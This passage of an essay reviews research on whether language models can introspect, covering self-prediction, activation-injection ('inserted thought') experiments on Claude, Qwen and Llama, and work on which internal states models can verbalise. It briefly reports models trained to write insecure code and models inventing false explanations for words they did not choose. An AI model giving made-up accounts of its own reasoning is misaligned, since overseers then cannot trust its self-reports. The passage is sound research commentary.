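GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. Too little training doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. Before this training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6 per cent of the time, about as often as it would have by always giving the most common answer.

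Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any information about the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so they depended at least partly on the model's current state.

The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their answers were. If a model would name a cat six times in ten, a bear three times and a bat once, then when asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" seven times in ten. The training examples included only each model's most likely answer, not these frequencies. Yet on a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3.

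Models had only a narrow ability to predict their own behaviour. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would back down when someone asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted whether it would back down with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's response with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

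*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) questions whether an advantage like Llama's in predicting itself shows introspection. Two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, so one may predict itself better than the other predicts it without introspecting. A fairer test would compare the model with one nearly identical to it. If the model predicts this near-twin's choices as well as its own, it may be relying on what the two share.

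Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. The probabilities a model gives to sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here" reflect its knowledge of grammar. One can also ask the model which sentence is better. If it has privileged access to its own states, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage.

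This is a serious objection to the general claim that models introspect, but it doesn't directly refute Binder and colleagues' findings. Their models did well only after training on thousands of examples of self-prediction, and the grammar test used models without that training. A stronger version of their experiment would train a nearly identical model to predict the first model's behavior.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own reply by silently producing it and then reading off the second letter. That would explain why it fails with stories, which are too long to produce in one pass through the network. People do something similar when they imagine hearing a joke to work out whether they would laugh. They learn whether they would laugh, which a friend would have to guess, but not what makes the joke funny to them.

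### Tendencies that the training never named

A model may also learn to behave in a certain way without reading a description of that behaviour. In "Tell Me About Yourself" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, then asked them to describe their attitude when choosing between two lotteries. Lindsey reports that they could answer "risk-seeking". Other models that had learnt to write insecure code could describe that code as insecure.

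These descriptions were accurate and depended on the training. Whether they meet the condition about outsiders depends on who the outsider is. Anyone who read the risky choices in the training examples could also conclude that the model would take risks. Binder and colleagues define introspection as knowledge that nobody could derive from the training data, so by their definition this probably isn't introspection. But someone who has only the finished model would have to offer it lotteries and observe its choices, while the model can answer immediately.

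Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options using randomly generated weights for the options' features. For example, a model might learn to give the size of a flat twice as much weight as its view. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models could not easily have guessed them from what buyers usually want. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explained their own choices by this kind of guessing.

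In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the controls were strong but repeat the study's own caution. A model might store the fact that it cares about size, much as it stores the capital of France, and recite it without monitoring how it chooses. A buyer can likewise know that she cares most about size and still fail to notice that she chose a particular flat for its view.

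### A thought about dust

Lindsey wanted to test knowledge of a state that a model was in at the time. He had worked on the tracing of Claude's addition, and this experiment also reaches inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. To find a pattern for dust, he recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations in another conversation:

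h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activations at one layer, v is the pattern for dust, and α sets how strongly to add it.

Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought". When Lindsey then inserted the pattern for dust, the model replied that dust seemed artificially prominent and didn't fit the conversation. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the full wording of such a prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The model is told that half the trials will contain an injection, and is asked whether it detects one and what the injected thought is about.

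An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to notice a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before using the word for that concept. The order matters because a model that had already written about dust could infer from its own text that dust was the inserted concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. With nothing inserted, the released Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials.

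This design meets the conditions better than conversation alone. The researcher knows the right answer because he inserted the pattern, and he can remove it to see whether the report changes. Someone who read only the prompt could not tell that the pattern represented dust. The experiment still relies on what the model says, but intervening on the mechanism gives the researcher a known internal state to check the report against.

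To check whether the insertion simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey inserted the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say yes any more often. It might also have claimed to notice a thought because this let it talk about dust, so he told it that if it noticed nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

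The model failed four times in five. Given the pattern for "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the insertion was too strong, the model talked about the concept instead of answering the question. Models that had only been pretrained reported a pattern so often when none had been inserted that their correct reports were not evidence that they could detect one.

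Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. He asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had also inserted the pattern for bread while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a story about why bread had come to mind. Inserting the pattern after the answer had no such effect.

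So the model checked the word against something left over from its earlier activity, beyond judging, as any reader could, that "bread" was odd. But its explanation of why it produced the word was still made up.

### Apples, hands and cows

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the insertion experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected an insertion in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither falsely reported an insertion in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But they named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9 per cent of the time for Qwen and 12.9 per cent for Llama.

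"Apple" accounted for 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete things unrelated to the inserted concept. They appeared about twelve words into the answer, while correct guesses appeared later, sometimes after more than forty words. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the insertion before the model began its answer, the model detected the insertion almost as often, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.

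They conclude that the models noticed that something was odd without knowing what. The correct guesses came later, when the insertion had pushed the models into talking about the concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details.

Even the evidence that the models noticed inserted thoughts was weaker than it looked. At many layers, the models were just as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that they had. At one of the better settings, Qwen agreed in 29 per cent of its coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported thoughts inserted into itself more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains. That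 seems right, but the effect is clearly smaller than the headline figures suggest.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether models that report an injected thought detect the injection itself or only that their state is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment the two always occurred together, so a correct answer could reflect either. To separate them, Singh and colleagues injected nothing and instead used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported an injected thought here too. When given a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from an injected thought.

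Outside researchers couldn't run the test on Claude because they have no access to its activations. Claude might do better, and Lindsey found that his models could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a word he had inserted as they read it. However, a model can name the word without knowing how it got there.

Singh and colleagues also examined tests in which a model is given sentences labelled according to its own activations, such as remarks about loving or hating a baby, and must label new ones. The model can do this fairly well. But a simple classifier given only the words, unprocessed by the network, did at least as well on some of these tests. When the researchers used arbitrary labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always giving the more common label. Those tests fail the condition about outsiders, which the insertion experiment meets by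 design.

The dispute remains unresolved. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) found that parts of a model involved in detecting anomalies also help it to report signals that arise without any insertion. This makes it more likely that the results of the insertion experiments apply outside their artificial setup. But according to the study, its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without special training.

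### What a model is ready to say

In a larger Anthropic study from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked which of a model's states it can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they worked out which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They averaged across a thousand texts to find patterns that have this effect in general, not just in one sentence.

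Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby as the sport it had thought of. They then split the model's full pattern for a concept into a part made up of these word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but replacing it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the remainder.

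The method also detects concepts that don't appear in the model's output. While Claude copied a sentence about an old painting, as instructed, and silently calculated 3² − 2, the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active. In another case, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective. When asked only to continue the passage, the model supplied an adjective, but the pattern for the word "adjective" didn't appear. It did appear when the model was asked which part of speech came next.

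Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, a shared store that makes the information reaching it available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Their results explain how a model could report some of its states but not others, since most of its activity lies outside the patterns that lead to words.

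But the rugby experiment doesn't by itself show self-knowledge. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. It starts with the usual opening, "I am thinking about", and the next word is "love". The report is true and has the right cause, but the model may not have recognised anything about itself before producing the word. He therefore adds a fourth condition, that the report must come from an internal representation of the state *as* a state of the model. He admits that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this. In a version of the inserted-thought test run by Gurnee and colleagues, the model reported the inserted concept in most trials, but they had already written the claim that it noticed a thought, so the model only had to name the concept.

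### From noticing a state to having a reason

Singh and colleagues argue that accurate reports can never establish this fourth condition by themselves. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some total passed a limit, and it would be right every time without representing itself. They want evidence of a separate mechanism that represents the model's own states, and they consider the work of Macar and colleagues a first step towards finding one.

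This standard is demanding, and it is not clear that people always meet it. Some philosophers, including Alex Byrne, think that a person asked whether she believes it is raining normally just considers whether it is raining, by looking at the street rather than examining her own mind. If that is how she knows what she believes, a model that predicts its answer by silently working it out is doing something fairly similar. But the method doesn't extend to understanding the process. Claude can't find out whether it carried the 1 by thinking again about whether 36 + 59 is 95, although it can find out what it believes the answer is.

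Plunkett's result on weights comes closest to showing knowledge of the process, because the weights concern what decides a choice. The insertion experiments show that a model can sometimes detect one artificial cause, and the bread experiment shows that a model can use its earlier activity and still give the wrong reason for what it said. This kind of knowledge seems patchy, so a model that can report one of its states may be unable to report another.

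The results add little to the evidence that models understand what they say. Reporting a thought about dust shows no more understanding of dust than discussing housework does. To understand its report, a model must also understand "injected thought", and the models that applied the phrase to an instruction in the prompt understood it loosely at best. A model that could only produce "I detect an injected thought" at the right moments would understand no more than Brandom's parrot, because it wouldn't know what follows from the claim.

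An inserted thought is therefore a poor guide to the world. Suppose a researcher tells a model that the street is wet all over and that the cleaning lorry has just gone past, then inserts the pattern for "rain" and asks whether it has rained. The insertion will probably push the model towards yes. If the model reports a thought about rain and then says that it has rained, it has noticed its state but not how that state affects its answer. Once John knew about the lights in the tie shop, he held back from saying what colour the tie was. A model that did the same would answer that rain keeps coming to mind, that someone may have put the thought there, and that the wet street is no reason to believe it has rained, since the lorry has just gone past.
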